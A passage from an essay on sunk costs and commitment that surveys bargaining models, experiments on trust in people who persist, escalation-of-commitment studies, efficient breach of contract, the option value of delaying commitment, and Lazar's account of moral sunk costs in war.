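The amount of money at stake matters. If every price were a thousand times larger, she would be choosing between 30,000 and nothing, and a sense of injury worth 45 would hardly affect her. This may be one reason why Carmichael and Macleod's subtitle includes the phrase "small stakes". Another is that with 40,000 at stake, it is worth paying a lawyer to write a contract.

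A shared idea of fairness could have the same effect. *Crying Over Spilt Milk* describes a norm under which each side first recovers what it has invested and the two then split the remainder equally. A supplier who must spend 55 on a tool to make a part worth 100 wouldn't build the tool if she expected an even split of the part's value, because she would receive only 50. Under the norm she would receive 55 plus half of the remaining 45, or 77.50. The paper shows that this norm can evolve under some conditions.

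Other models are less encouraging. Dawid and MacLeod, in *Hold-up and the evolution of investment and bargaining norms*, consider partners who must both invest, and find that efficient arrangements don't in general survive in the long run. They suggest this may help explain why people need institutions such as firms. In *Evolution, Investment, and Bargaining* (2023), an investor's share of the proceeds falls as her costs rise, because someone who has spent more has more to lose if the deal collapses and so takes fewer risks in bargaining. A concern for sunk costs can therefore solve the hold-up problem, but people won't necessarily develop one that does.

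### Hiding a bad bet

Most people who honour sunk costs aren't bargaining with anyone. Doody argues in *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy* that they may still have a social reason for honouring them, namely that they want a plausible and flattering story about themselves. He gives the same reason for sticking to earlier choices on a game show.

Suppose you paid 100 dollars for an opera ticket, and on the night you would rather stay at home. If you had found the ticket, you would stay in without hesitation, but because you bought it you feel you ought to go. Doody compares you with someone who went to the box office only to change a 1,000-dollar bill. The clerk mistakenly gave her nine 100-dollar bills and an opera ticket that looked like a tenth. She has also lost 100 dollars and has a ticket, yet Doody thinks she would feel no pressure to go. If he is right, the lost money can't fully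 explain why you feel you ought to go.

He also doesn't think the explanation is that you formed a plan and feel bound to it. You may have bought the ticket just to have the option of going. Staying at home would then be consistent with your plan, but many people would still feel uneasy about it.

Doody's explanation is that staying at home would reveal diachronic misfortune, which you suffer when your choices over time lead to an outcome that is worse, by your own standards, than another you could have reached. Buying a ticket and staying in is worse than staying in and keeping the 100 dollars. If you go, nobody can see that you would rather have stayed at home, and your choices look as if they worked out. The woman who got her ticket by accident has no bad choice to hide, since she never chose to buy it.

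On this account, the pressure to go should disappear when going would hide nothing. If a blizzard is so dangerous that nobody could believe you wanted to go out, Doody expects you to feel free to stay at home. He cites several studies in which the sunk cost effect shrank when it was clear that investing further would be worse than never having begun, though he calls this evidence scant.

The account can also explain why people sometimes abandon projects too early. Suppose someone buys an old house to renovate and resell, and then the market falls. She will lose money either way, but less if she finishes the work. Experiments by Heath suggest that people in this position tend to stop investing. A habit of following plans can't explain this, because these people abandon their plans. Doody suggests that finishing would make the loss obvious, whereas selling early and putting the money elsewhere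 makes it harder for others to see.

Doody defends wanting such a story for its own sake by comparing the desire to a taste for sweet things. People probably acquired the taste because sugar provides energy, but it isn't unreasonable to enjoy an artificial sweetener that provides none. Likewise, he thinks it needn't be irrational to go to the opera for the sake of the story, as long as nothing more important outweighs it.

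An economist could accept almost all of this. If going protects your reputation or satisfies a desire, that is a future benefit, which counts under the sunk cost rule like any other. Doody acknowledges the worry that he has justified something other than honouring sunk costs. His argument also leaves open how much the story is worth. It might justify a dull evening at the opera, but hardly another decade in a finance career you no longer enjoy (another of his examples).

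It is also somewhat odd to earn a partner's confidence by hiding a mistake from him. If people know that others persist to cover up bad bets, persistence should impress them less, and experiments could test whether it does.

### Do people trust those who persist?

The Prindle Institute (2022) extends Nozick's case to other people. If a friend doubts that you will come to the concert, you can show him that you have already bought a ticket. If he also knows that you hate wasting money, he has good reason to believe you.

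Firms can use spending in a similar way. Walton borrows an example from the political theorist Jon Elster, in which an electronics company buys equipment to convince a rival that it is serious about a market. But the company doesn't need to honour sunk costs for this to work. Once it owns the equipment, it can produce more cheaply than a firm that still has to buy some, so the rival should expect it to stay. Steele makes the same point about the ticket.

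Umphres (2020), in *Essays on Judgment and Decision Making*, ran four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults to test how people judge those who persist. Across three domains, people rated decision makers who added to an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who didn't. The pattern reversed when there had been no earlier investment, so the raters weren't simply admiring a willingness to spend. The effect also held when real money was at stake.

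Charles Dorison, Umphres and Jennifer Lerner studied trust in two further experiments with 2,198 participants, which they later published in a journal. Outside observers trusted decision makers who escalated their commitment to a failing course of action 29 per cent more than those who scaled it back. The escalators were also 15 per cent more trustworthy. Escalation was a surprisingly robust signal of trustworthiness even when decision makers had a strategic incentive to persist, and so a reason to fake it.

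These results answer part of the worry about Doody's argument, since observers do trust people who persist, and seem to be right to. But the experiments compared people who chose to persist with people who chose to stop, and the two groups may already have differed in character. So the 15 per cent doesn't show that persisting makes anyone more trustworthy, or that someone who took up the habit to gain trust would deserve it. How a person handles a failing investment is also only indirect evidence of whether she will keep a promise, since someone who is quick to sell a bad stock may never break her word.

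Honouring other people's expenses is closer to keeping a promise than honouring one's own, because a promisee has often spent something relying on the promise. *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (Christopher Olivola, 2018) reports eight experiments on this with 6,076 participants. In its scenarios, participants leaned towards the option that someone else had paid for, regardless of how close they were to that person or whether that person would see them honour the expense.

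That last result is hard to explain if people only want to impress others, though Doody could reply that people want a good story even without an audience. It also suggests that someone who takes your expenses seriously behind your back may be reliable. But the person who paid may gain nothing from the sacrifice. If a friend gives you an expensive ticket and you make yourself go to a bad play he will never ask about, you lose an evening and he doesn't get his money back.

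These scenarios shouldn't carry too much weight. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* notes that the interpersonal effect had not yet been tested in actual behaviour, and reports two pre-registered experiments designed to do so.

### What the habit costs

A reluctance to waste money can keep people in bad projects as well as good ones. It may get Nozick to his concerts but also keep a student in the wrong degree. Hong and Zhao mention a case in which it makes present bias worse. At an all-you-can-eat buffet, the diner's appetite already tempts her to eat too much, and having paid a flat price gives her another reason to.

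Carmichael and Macleod mention a common claim that small investors lose money because they sell their winning shares and hold on to the losing ones, hoping to recover what they paid. The same concern with recovering past costs protected the supplier, because the buyer knew how she felt and raised his offer. It doesn't help investors in this way, because their feelings about selling at a loss don't raise the share price.

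Persisting may do the most harm when one person earns the trust and others bear the losses. Walton discusses the Osprey, an experimental military aircraft that crashed in April 2000, killing 19 marines. A Marine spokesman said that the project had continued despite its problems because so much public money had already gone into it. Walton doesn't claim to know whether the Osprey was worth continuing, but he notes that voters may treat cancelling a project as an admission of failure, so a politician can have good reasons of his own to continue a project that is bad for the public. If voters resemble the observers in Umphres's experiments, they reward him for continuing.

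*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that the sunk cost bias may even be useful to individuals. The convincing examples of harm, it argues, come mostly from organisations, where competition and other non-psychological causes are probably responsible. If so, the habit is less harmful to individuals than its reputation suggests, but that doesn't help an organisation whose leaders look stronger when they refuse to stop.

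Even where the habit helps, it has a drawback. Zhang, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Sunk Cost Effect, Self-Control, and Contract Design*, model customers of health clubs and online courses who are present-biased and who regret wasting what they have paid. Paying in advance can commit these customers to using the service more, but it also makes them less flexible. A gym member who would do better to rest, or to go running with a friend, may go to the gym because she has paid.

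A device designed for the purpose can avoid some of this. Suppose that on a lazy evening, staying at home is worth 10 dollars more to the ticket holder than going out, although she will be glad afterwards if she goes. She could give a friend 20 dollars, which he will return if she goes to the concert or is ill. Staying in out of laziness would then cost her 20 dollars, so she goes, even if she ignores sunk costs. A ticket makes no exception for illness, though Doody thinks that illness would usually outweigh the pressure to use one. The supplier can likewise ask the buyer for a deposit, which protects the supplier even if the buyer has no idea how she feels.

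Such devices have drawbacks. The friend must be willing to keep the 20 dollars, someone has to think of the exceptions in advance, and each new temptation needs a new arrangement. A dislike of waste needs no preparation and may help in situations that nobody foresaw, but a person can't turn it off when she makes investment decisions. Someone who already has it may as well use it by buying her tickets early, but for anyone else, giving a friend 20 dollars is a much easier way to get to the concert than learning to honour sunk costs.

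## When a commitment should be given up

People who keep putting money into a failing project often describe this as loyalty. A manager may say she is standing by her product, or that the company has made a commitment and must see it through. She is treating the money already spent as if it were a promise. Someone who breaks a promise because its costs lie in the past makes the opposite mistake, dismissing an obligation as a sunk cost.

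### Standing by a bad investment

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had 240 business students play the financial officer of a company whose earnings were falling. Some of them first saw ten years of sales and profits for the consumer and industrial divisions, then had to give an extra 10 million dollars for research and development, all of it to one division. The others were told that someone else had already made this choice. Five years later in the story, either the chosen division had returned to profit while the other sank further into loss, or the reverse had happened. Every student then divided 20 million dollars between the divisions as they liked.

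*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports results for the 119 students who had made the first choice themselves. On average, they gave their division 64.8 per cent of the new money (about 13 million dollars) if it had done badly and 46 per cent (about 9 million) if it had done well. The difference was smaller among students who had inherited someone else's choice.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students had too little information to know which division would earn more from the money, so they could have justified backing either one. The result suggests that people treat their own failing choices differently, but it doesn't show that they invest badly.

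Later studies have often failed to find the effect. When Singer and Singer repeated the condition in which students had chosen a division that then did badly, 96 people gave it only 46 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues changed the decision to one about advertising or product design and made seven comparisons, with a total of 365 people. Averaged across these, people reinvested 54.1 per cent after bad results and 55.2 per cent after good ones. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) used Staw's original story, also with 365 people, and found that participants gave more to successful divisions regardless of who had made the first choice. Unlike Staw, however, they didn't ask people to justify that choice in writing, and writing down reasons may make people keener to defend a decision. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025),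 found partial support for Staw.

Suppose a manager puts another 13 million dollars into a losing division because she chose it. She has a duty to the company's owners, who would be better off if she put the money where it would earn more. Armstrong and colleagues note that she may gain by keeping the division open, since closing it would leave a failure on her record. Calling her decision loyalty makes it harder to see that her interests conflict with the owners'.

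She may also feel that she owes it to the people who did the work to continue. In four experiments with 1,481 people, *Evidence for an Interpersonal Sunk Cost Effect in the absence of Waste* found that another person's past effort made people more willing to continue, sometimes more than their own effort did. Social expectations may explain this. But hard work by itself doesn't give a colleague a claim on more of the owners' money. If the manager assured him she would fund the project for another year, and he turned down a job because of that, he does have a claim, though perhaps only to a year's pay.

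### Four questions to ask before stopping

To tell a failing project from a commitment that still binds, an agent can ask:

1. Does anyone else have a claim to what I said I would do, and would they release me?
2. Has something changed that the commitment was not meant to cover?
3. Would carrying it out still serve its purpose?
4. If I don't carry it out, can I tell people in time and make up for what they lose?

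Suppose a man has spent six years of weekends restoring a wooden boat, and then finds that the hull is rotten. He wanted to go sailing, and he could buy a sound second-hand boat for less than a new hull. Nobody is waiting for the boat, so he can stop without asking anyone. The fresh-start test leaves out other people, but it works well here because nobody else is involved. If his sister had paid for the timber on the understanding that they would sail together, he should talk to her before stopping.

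Hume's early farmer, who has had his neighbour's help and must now decide whether to return it, is in a different position. He should return it, because his neighbour has a claim on him and hasn't released him, and because nothing has changed since he gave his word. A day in the other field will be exactly the burden he expected.

Suppose hail flattens the neighbour's corn overnight. Keeping the promise to help harvest it would be pointless, but the early farmer still has the corn his neighbour helped bring in, so he still owes him something. He should offer a day's work on something else, or some of the grain.

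An emergency can also excuse someone from keeping a promise. Suppose a woman has promised to drive a friend to the airport at six, but at five her son has a severe asthma attack and she has to take him to hospital. Her friend would release her at once if she asked, and neither of them had meant the promise to cover a case like this. If she calls him at five, he can take a taxi for 50 dollars, but if he doesn't find out until half past six, he may miss his flight and lose a 400-dollar ticket. Her son's illness excuses her from driving, but probably not from making a one-minute call. It is less clear whether she should also pay for the taxi, though many people would offer.

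Heavy traffic would not excuse her, because her friend asked for a promise so that he wouldn't have to worry about ordinary inconveniences. A better invitation for the same evening would not excuse her either.

It is harder to say what she should do if her values have changed. In *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, Bagchi (2018) argues that people who go on thinking and learning ought to revise their commitments, so changing one's mind is often not just weakness. The legal philosopher Dori Kimel had suggested that promising leaves enough room for this, partly because people usually make promises within relationships where the promisee ought to release a promisor if the promise becomes a heavy burden. Bagchi replies that this helps only if the promisee also sees the promisor's reason as a good one. A friend will understand about the hospital, but he may not accept her caring less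 about their friendship as a good reason to release her.

Kimel also pointed out that people can attach conditions to their promises. Bagchi observes that this works only for conditions outside the promisor's control. The woman can promise to drive her friend unless she has to work. But if she promises to drive him unless she decides he isn't worth the trouble, she hasn't promised anything.

### Promises to oneself

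Someone who makes a promise to herself is both promisor and promisee, so it seems she can release herself whenever she likes. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound". In 1959, the philosopher Marcus Singer used a similar argument against the idea that people have any duties to themselves.

Daniel Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020), answers that people can release themselves from a promise made to oneself and that there is nothing incoherent about this. After all, a friend who would release you as soon as you asked still has a claim on you until you ask. A woman who promises herself that she will run on Wednesday releases herself if she thinks it over and decides that her knee needs a rest, but she breaks her promise if she stays on the sofa and avoids thinking about it. Such a promise is still weak, since a moment's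 thought is enough to undo it.

One could argue that some releases from a promise don't count. Someone who bullies a promisee into releasing him is still bound. Perhaps the runner is also still bound if she releases herself only out of the laziness her promise was meant to overcome. Ulysses had his crew to apply a rule like this, but the runner has to decide for herself whether she is injured or lazy, at a time when she wants to stay on the sofa.

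Another idea is that the promisor and promisee are the same person at different times. If the promisee is the woman as she was on Sunday, nobody can release her on Wednesday, even if her knee is badly swollen. Mark, the 11-year-old who dislikes girls, could also bind himself for life. If the promisee is the woman as she will be next month, fitter or less fit, she can't ask for a release until it is too late. In either case the promise binds her, but too rigidly.

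A promise to oneself may therefore be little more than a resolution, and Holton thinks people should be slow to reconsider resolutions. The runner can still use the questions about changed circumstances and purpose to tell a good reason for stopping from an excuse. If she wants a more binding promise, she can make it to a friend, who will then have a say in whether her knee is bad enough to justify stopping.

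### Paying to break a contract

Bagchi thinks that contract law should tolerate a change of mind more readily than the morality of promising does, because a liberal state shouldn't favour people who value constancy over people who value growth. In English and American law, someone who breaks a contract usually has to pay damages rather than do what she agreed to do. Some economists and lawyers argue that she should break it whenever she would still come out ahead after paying damages, which they call efficient breach.

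Suppose a seller has agreed to deliver a machine for 100 to a buyer who values it at 120. Before the buyer pays, a third party offers the seller 150. If she keeps the contract, she gets 100 and the buyer gains 20. If she sells to the third party and pays the buyer 20 in damages, she keeps 130 and the buyer still gains 20.

More generally, let k be the contract price, v the value of the machine to the buyer, and p the third party's offer. The buyer expected to gain v − k, so that is what she has to pay him. She does better by breaking the contract only if

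p − (v − k) > k, or p > v.

So she sells to the third party only when he offers more than the machine is worth to the buyer. If she did not have to compensate the buyer, she would break the contract for any offer above 100. She might then sell for 110 to someone who valued the machine at only 110, gaining 10 while the buyer lost 20. Because she must pay the buyer 20 in damages, she would keep only 90 of that offer, so she delivers the machine as agreed.

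Even this defence of breach therefore takes the promisee's loss into account, so it does not support taking the benefits of a promise and then breaking it without paying.

The buyer may be worse off than this calculation suggests. If he has to spend 15 on a lawyer to collect his 20, he keeps only 5. Daniel Friedmann, in *The Efficient Breach Fallacy* (1989), objected that the seller is taking an opportunity that belongs to the buyer. If she had delivered the machine, he could have sold it to the third party himself and gained 50. She could also have asked him to release her, and he could have demanded a share of the extra money in return. Defenders of efficient breach can answer that bargaining takes time and sometimes fails, in which case the machine may never reach the person who values it most.

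In *The Divergence of Contract and Promise* (2007), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin objects on moral grounds that people who make a promise ought to do what they promised, and can't choose to pay instead unless the promisee agrees. She thinks a legal system that encourages people to break agreements for profit makes it harder for them to maintain the habit of keeping their word, which they also need outside the courts.

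Daniel Markovits and Alan Schwartz replied in *The Myth of Efficient Breach* (2011) that commercial sellers often promise either to deliver the goods or to pay the buyer what the goods would have been worth to him. A seller who pays has then kept her promise, and she may have charged a lower price in return for having the choice. This is a good answer when both sides understand the contract that way, as experienced traders may, but it is less convincing for a couple who have booked a hall for their wedding.

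Most people seem to side with Shiffrin. In questionnaires that Tess Wilkinson-Ryan and Jonathan Baron reported in *Moral Judgment and Moral Heuristics in Breach of Contract* (2009), people judged a breach more harshly when someone broke the contract to make a profit than to avoid a loss. The promisee lost the same amount either way, so people were responding to the motive. But Wilkinson-Ryan found in a later experiment that people were more willing to break a contract if it stated what a breach would cost. Many people apparently come to see payment as an acceptable alternative to performance once both sides have agreed on it, much as Markovits and Schwartz suggest.

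### Waiting to commit

Someone who may later regret a commitment can also put off making it. In *Commitment as Irreversible Investment* (1992), Haubrich and Ritter compare committing to a policy with building a factory that nobody can resell. In both cases, waiting has option value, because you can still commit later but can't undo a commitment.

Their example is a bank regulator who can either rescue failing banks or refuse. In good times, refusing is worth 6.2 and rescuing is worth 4.2. In a crisis, refusing is worth 0, because it starts a panic, while rescuing is still worth 4.2. Times are good now, there is an even chance of a crisis in the next period, and a regulator who commits himself to refusing must go on refusing. Over the two periods, his choices are worth:

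- Commit now: 6.2 + ½(6.2 + 0) = 9.3
- Never commit: 4.2 + ½(4.2 + 4.2) = 8.4
- Wait a period, then decide: 4.2 + ½(6.2 + 4.2) = 9.4

If the regulator had to choose once and for all, he should commit. But he does slightly better by waiting, because he gives up 2 now for an even chance of saving 4.2. Haubrich and Ritter add that only the bad outcome matters to this comparison, which they call the bad news principle. If refusing were worth twice as much in good times next period, committing and waiting would improve by the same amount, since a regulator who waits can still commit then.

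The example leaves out the banks' own choices. Banks that expect a rescue may take more risks, and that would make waiting more expensive. When people keep their options open, they often make things harder for others too. A guest who answers "maybe" to a dinner invitation can still accept a better one, but his host doesn't know how much food to buy.

The regulator would have no reason to wait if he could commit himself to refusing only in good times. But Haubrich and Ritter's *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules* (1995) points out that governments, like people who write private contracts, can't list every contingency in advance. Governments therefore have to use simple rules, which they will sometimes regret.

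Haubrich and Ritter illustrate this with a central bank that can either promise zero inflation permanently or respond to each shock as it comes. The promise is better on average, but with their numbers it does worse in any year when a shock to output exceeds about 1.2 per cent. If the bank can wait, it should commit only when the current shock is smaller than 1.02 per cent, which means waiting about 30 per cent of the time. When they increased the variance of the shocks by a tenth, the share of time spent waiting rose to about 35 per cent.

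Option value can also be a reason to keep a commitment. A government that gives up a rule may find it slow and difficult to convince people that it has adopted the rule again, but if it keeps the rule, it can still give it up next year. So it may be better to put up with a moderately bad year than to abandon the rule at once. The same is true of a friendship or business partnership that would be hard to restart.

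A rule with an escape clause can do better than either a rigid rule or no rule. Robert Flood and Peter Isard proposed in 1989 that a central bank should follow a simple rule in normal times and set it aside in extreme ones. In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 version, the government can overrule an independent central banker but suffers a penalty each time, so it does so only after a large shock. Without the penalty, it would overrule her whenever some surprise inflation looked useful. The public would expect this, just as a friend would expect you to back out of a promise to drive them "unless I change my mind" whenever it suited you.

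Most everyday promises have unwritten escape clauses. The woman whose son fell ill used one, and she showed her friend that she wasn't using it lightly by calling him and offering to pay for his taxi.

### When carrying on harms other people

Sometimes a commitment harms people who never agreed to it. Suppose a government judges that defending a region from invasion would justify at most 1,000 civilian deaths. It fights, 1,000 civilians die, and it has gained nothing. Its generals now have good evidence that they can win with another 800 deaths. If the government had expected 1,800 deaths, it would have been wrong to start fighting. Should it stop now?

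In *Moral Sunk Costs*, the philosopher Seth Lazar asks whether past deaths can count against fighting on. Kelly considered whether they can be a reason to continue. On Lazar's Quota View, the government has used up its quota of 1,000 deaths and must stop. On the Prospective View, only future deaths matter, so the government may continue because the 800 still to come are fewer than 1,000.

Lazar compares these views without the uncertainties of war by imagining a trolley that is about to kill five people. If you pull a lever, there is a 50 per cent chance that the trolley will stop harmlessly. Otherwise it will kill one person on a side track and loop back towards the five. Someone else will then take the victim's place, and you will have the same choice again. You know the odds. Suppose that saving five lives justifies causing at most one expected death.

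After one unlucky pull, the Quota View forbids another, even if the next person on the side track would risk losing only a finger. It is hard to believe that you should let five people die to avoid that. But the Prospective View seems too permissive, since if it was right to pull the lever once, it is right to pull it a hundredth time, after 99 people have died. (Before you begin, a plan to keep pulling until the trolley stops has an expected cost of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 death, so it is just acceptable.)

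Lazar defends a position between the two, the Discount View. He thinks you have two kinds of reason to save the five. The first is that their lives are worth living, and this reason is as strong after ten failures as it was at the start. The second is that they are people with a claim to your help, and this reason weakens as others die for their sake.

He doubts that it weakens steeply, but he doesn't give a rate. Suppose, for example, that the value of their lives would by itself justify 0.4 expected deaths, and that their claim adds 0.6 at first, an amount that halves with each death. The limit starts at 1 and falls to 0.7 after the first death, 0.55 after the second and 0.475 after the third. Each pull risks half a death, so you should stop after three people have died. But the limit never falls below 0.4, so you may always take a one in a thousand risk of killing someone.

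Lazar gives several reasons why the five's claim to be rescued weakens. One is fairness. If you have already pulled the lever twice, the five have had a 75 per cent chance of being saved, while the person now on the side track would have only a 50 per cent chance of surviving a third pull. He can reasonably say that it is his turn to be protected. Another is that the five could never make an equal sacrifice for others once more than five people have died for them. Lazar also argues that the five would owe compensation for the deaths, and that this debt would grow beyond what they could pay. This last argument is weaker, because being in debt doesn't usually reduce a person's claim to be rescued.

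Lazar thinks that if five different people replaced the original five after your first pull, you should start counting from zero again, because nobody has yet died for the new five. For the same reason, he thinks past costs usually matter more in a war, which mostly protects the same population throughout, than in environmental policy, whose beneficiaries change over the decades.

The Discount View is consistent with the sunk cost rule because Lazar treats the three deaths as something that changes what you owe, as the loan from Anna does, and not as a loss to subtract.

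Jeff McMahan, who defends the Prospective View, has another explanation for why people feel they should eventually stop. In real life, repeated failure is evidence that the next attempt will fail too. Lazar replies that even when he imagines knowing the odds for certain, he still thinks he should stop. But real governments never know the odds, so McMahan's point may matter more to them than Lazar's. A government that has lost 1,000 civilians for nothing should be very suspicious of a forecast that losing 800 more will be enough.

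It may also seem absurd that someone arriving at the lever should have to ask how many times you have pulled it. Lazar answers that people often need to know a situation's history to tell what they owe, as when someone has made a promise or signed a contract.

Anyone who accepts the Discount View should ask before the first pull whether she will be able to stop when she should. Lazar thinks a government can have a reason not to start a war if it knows that its voters or generals would treat losses as a reason to go on.
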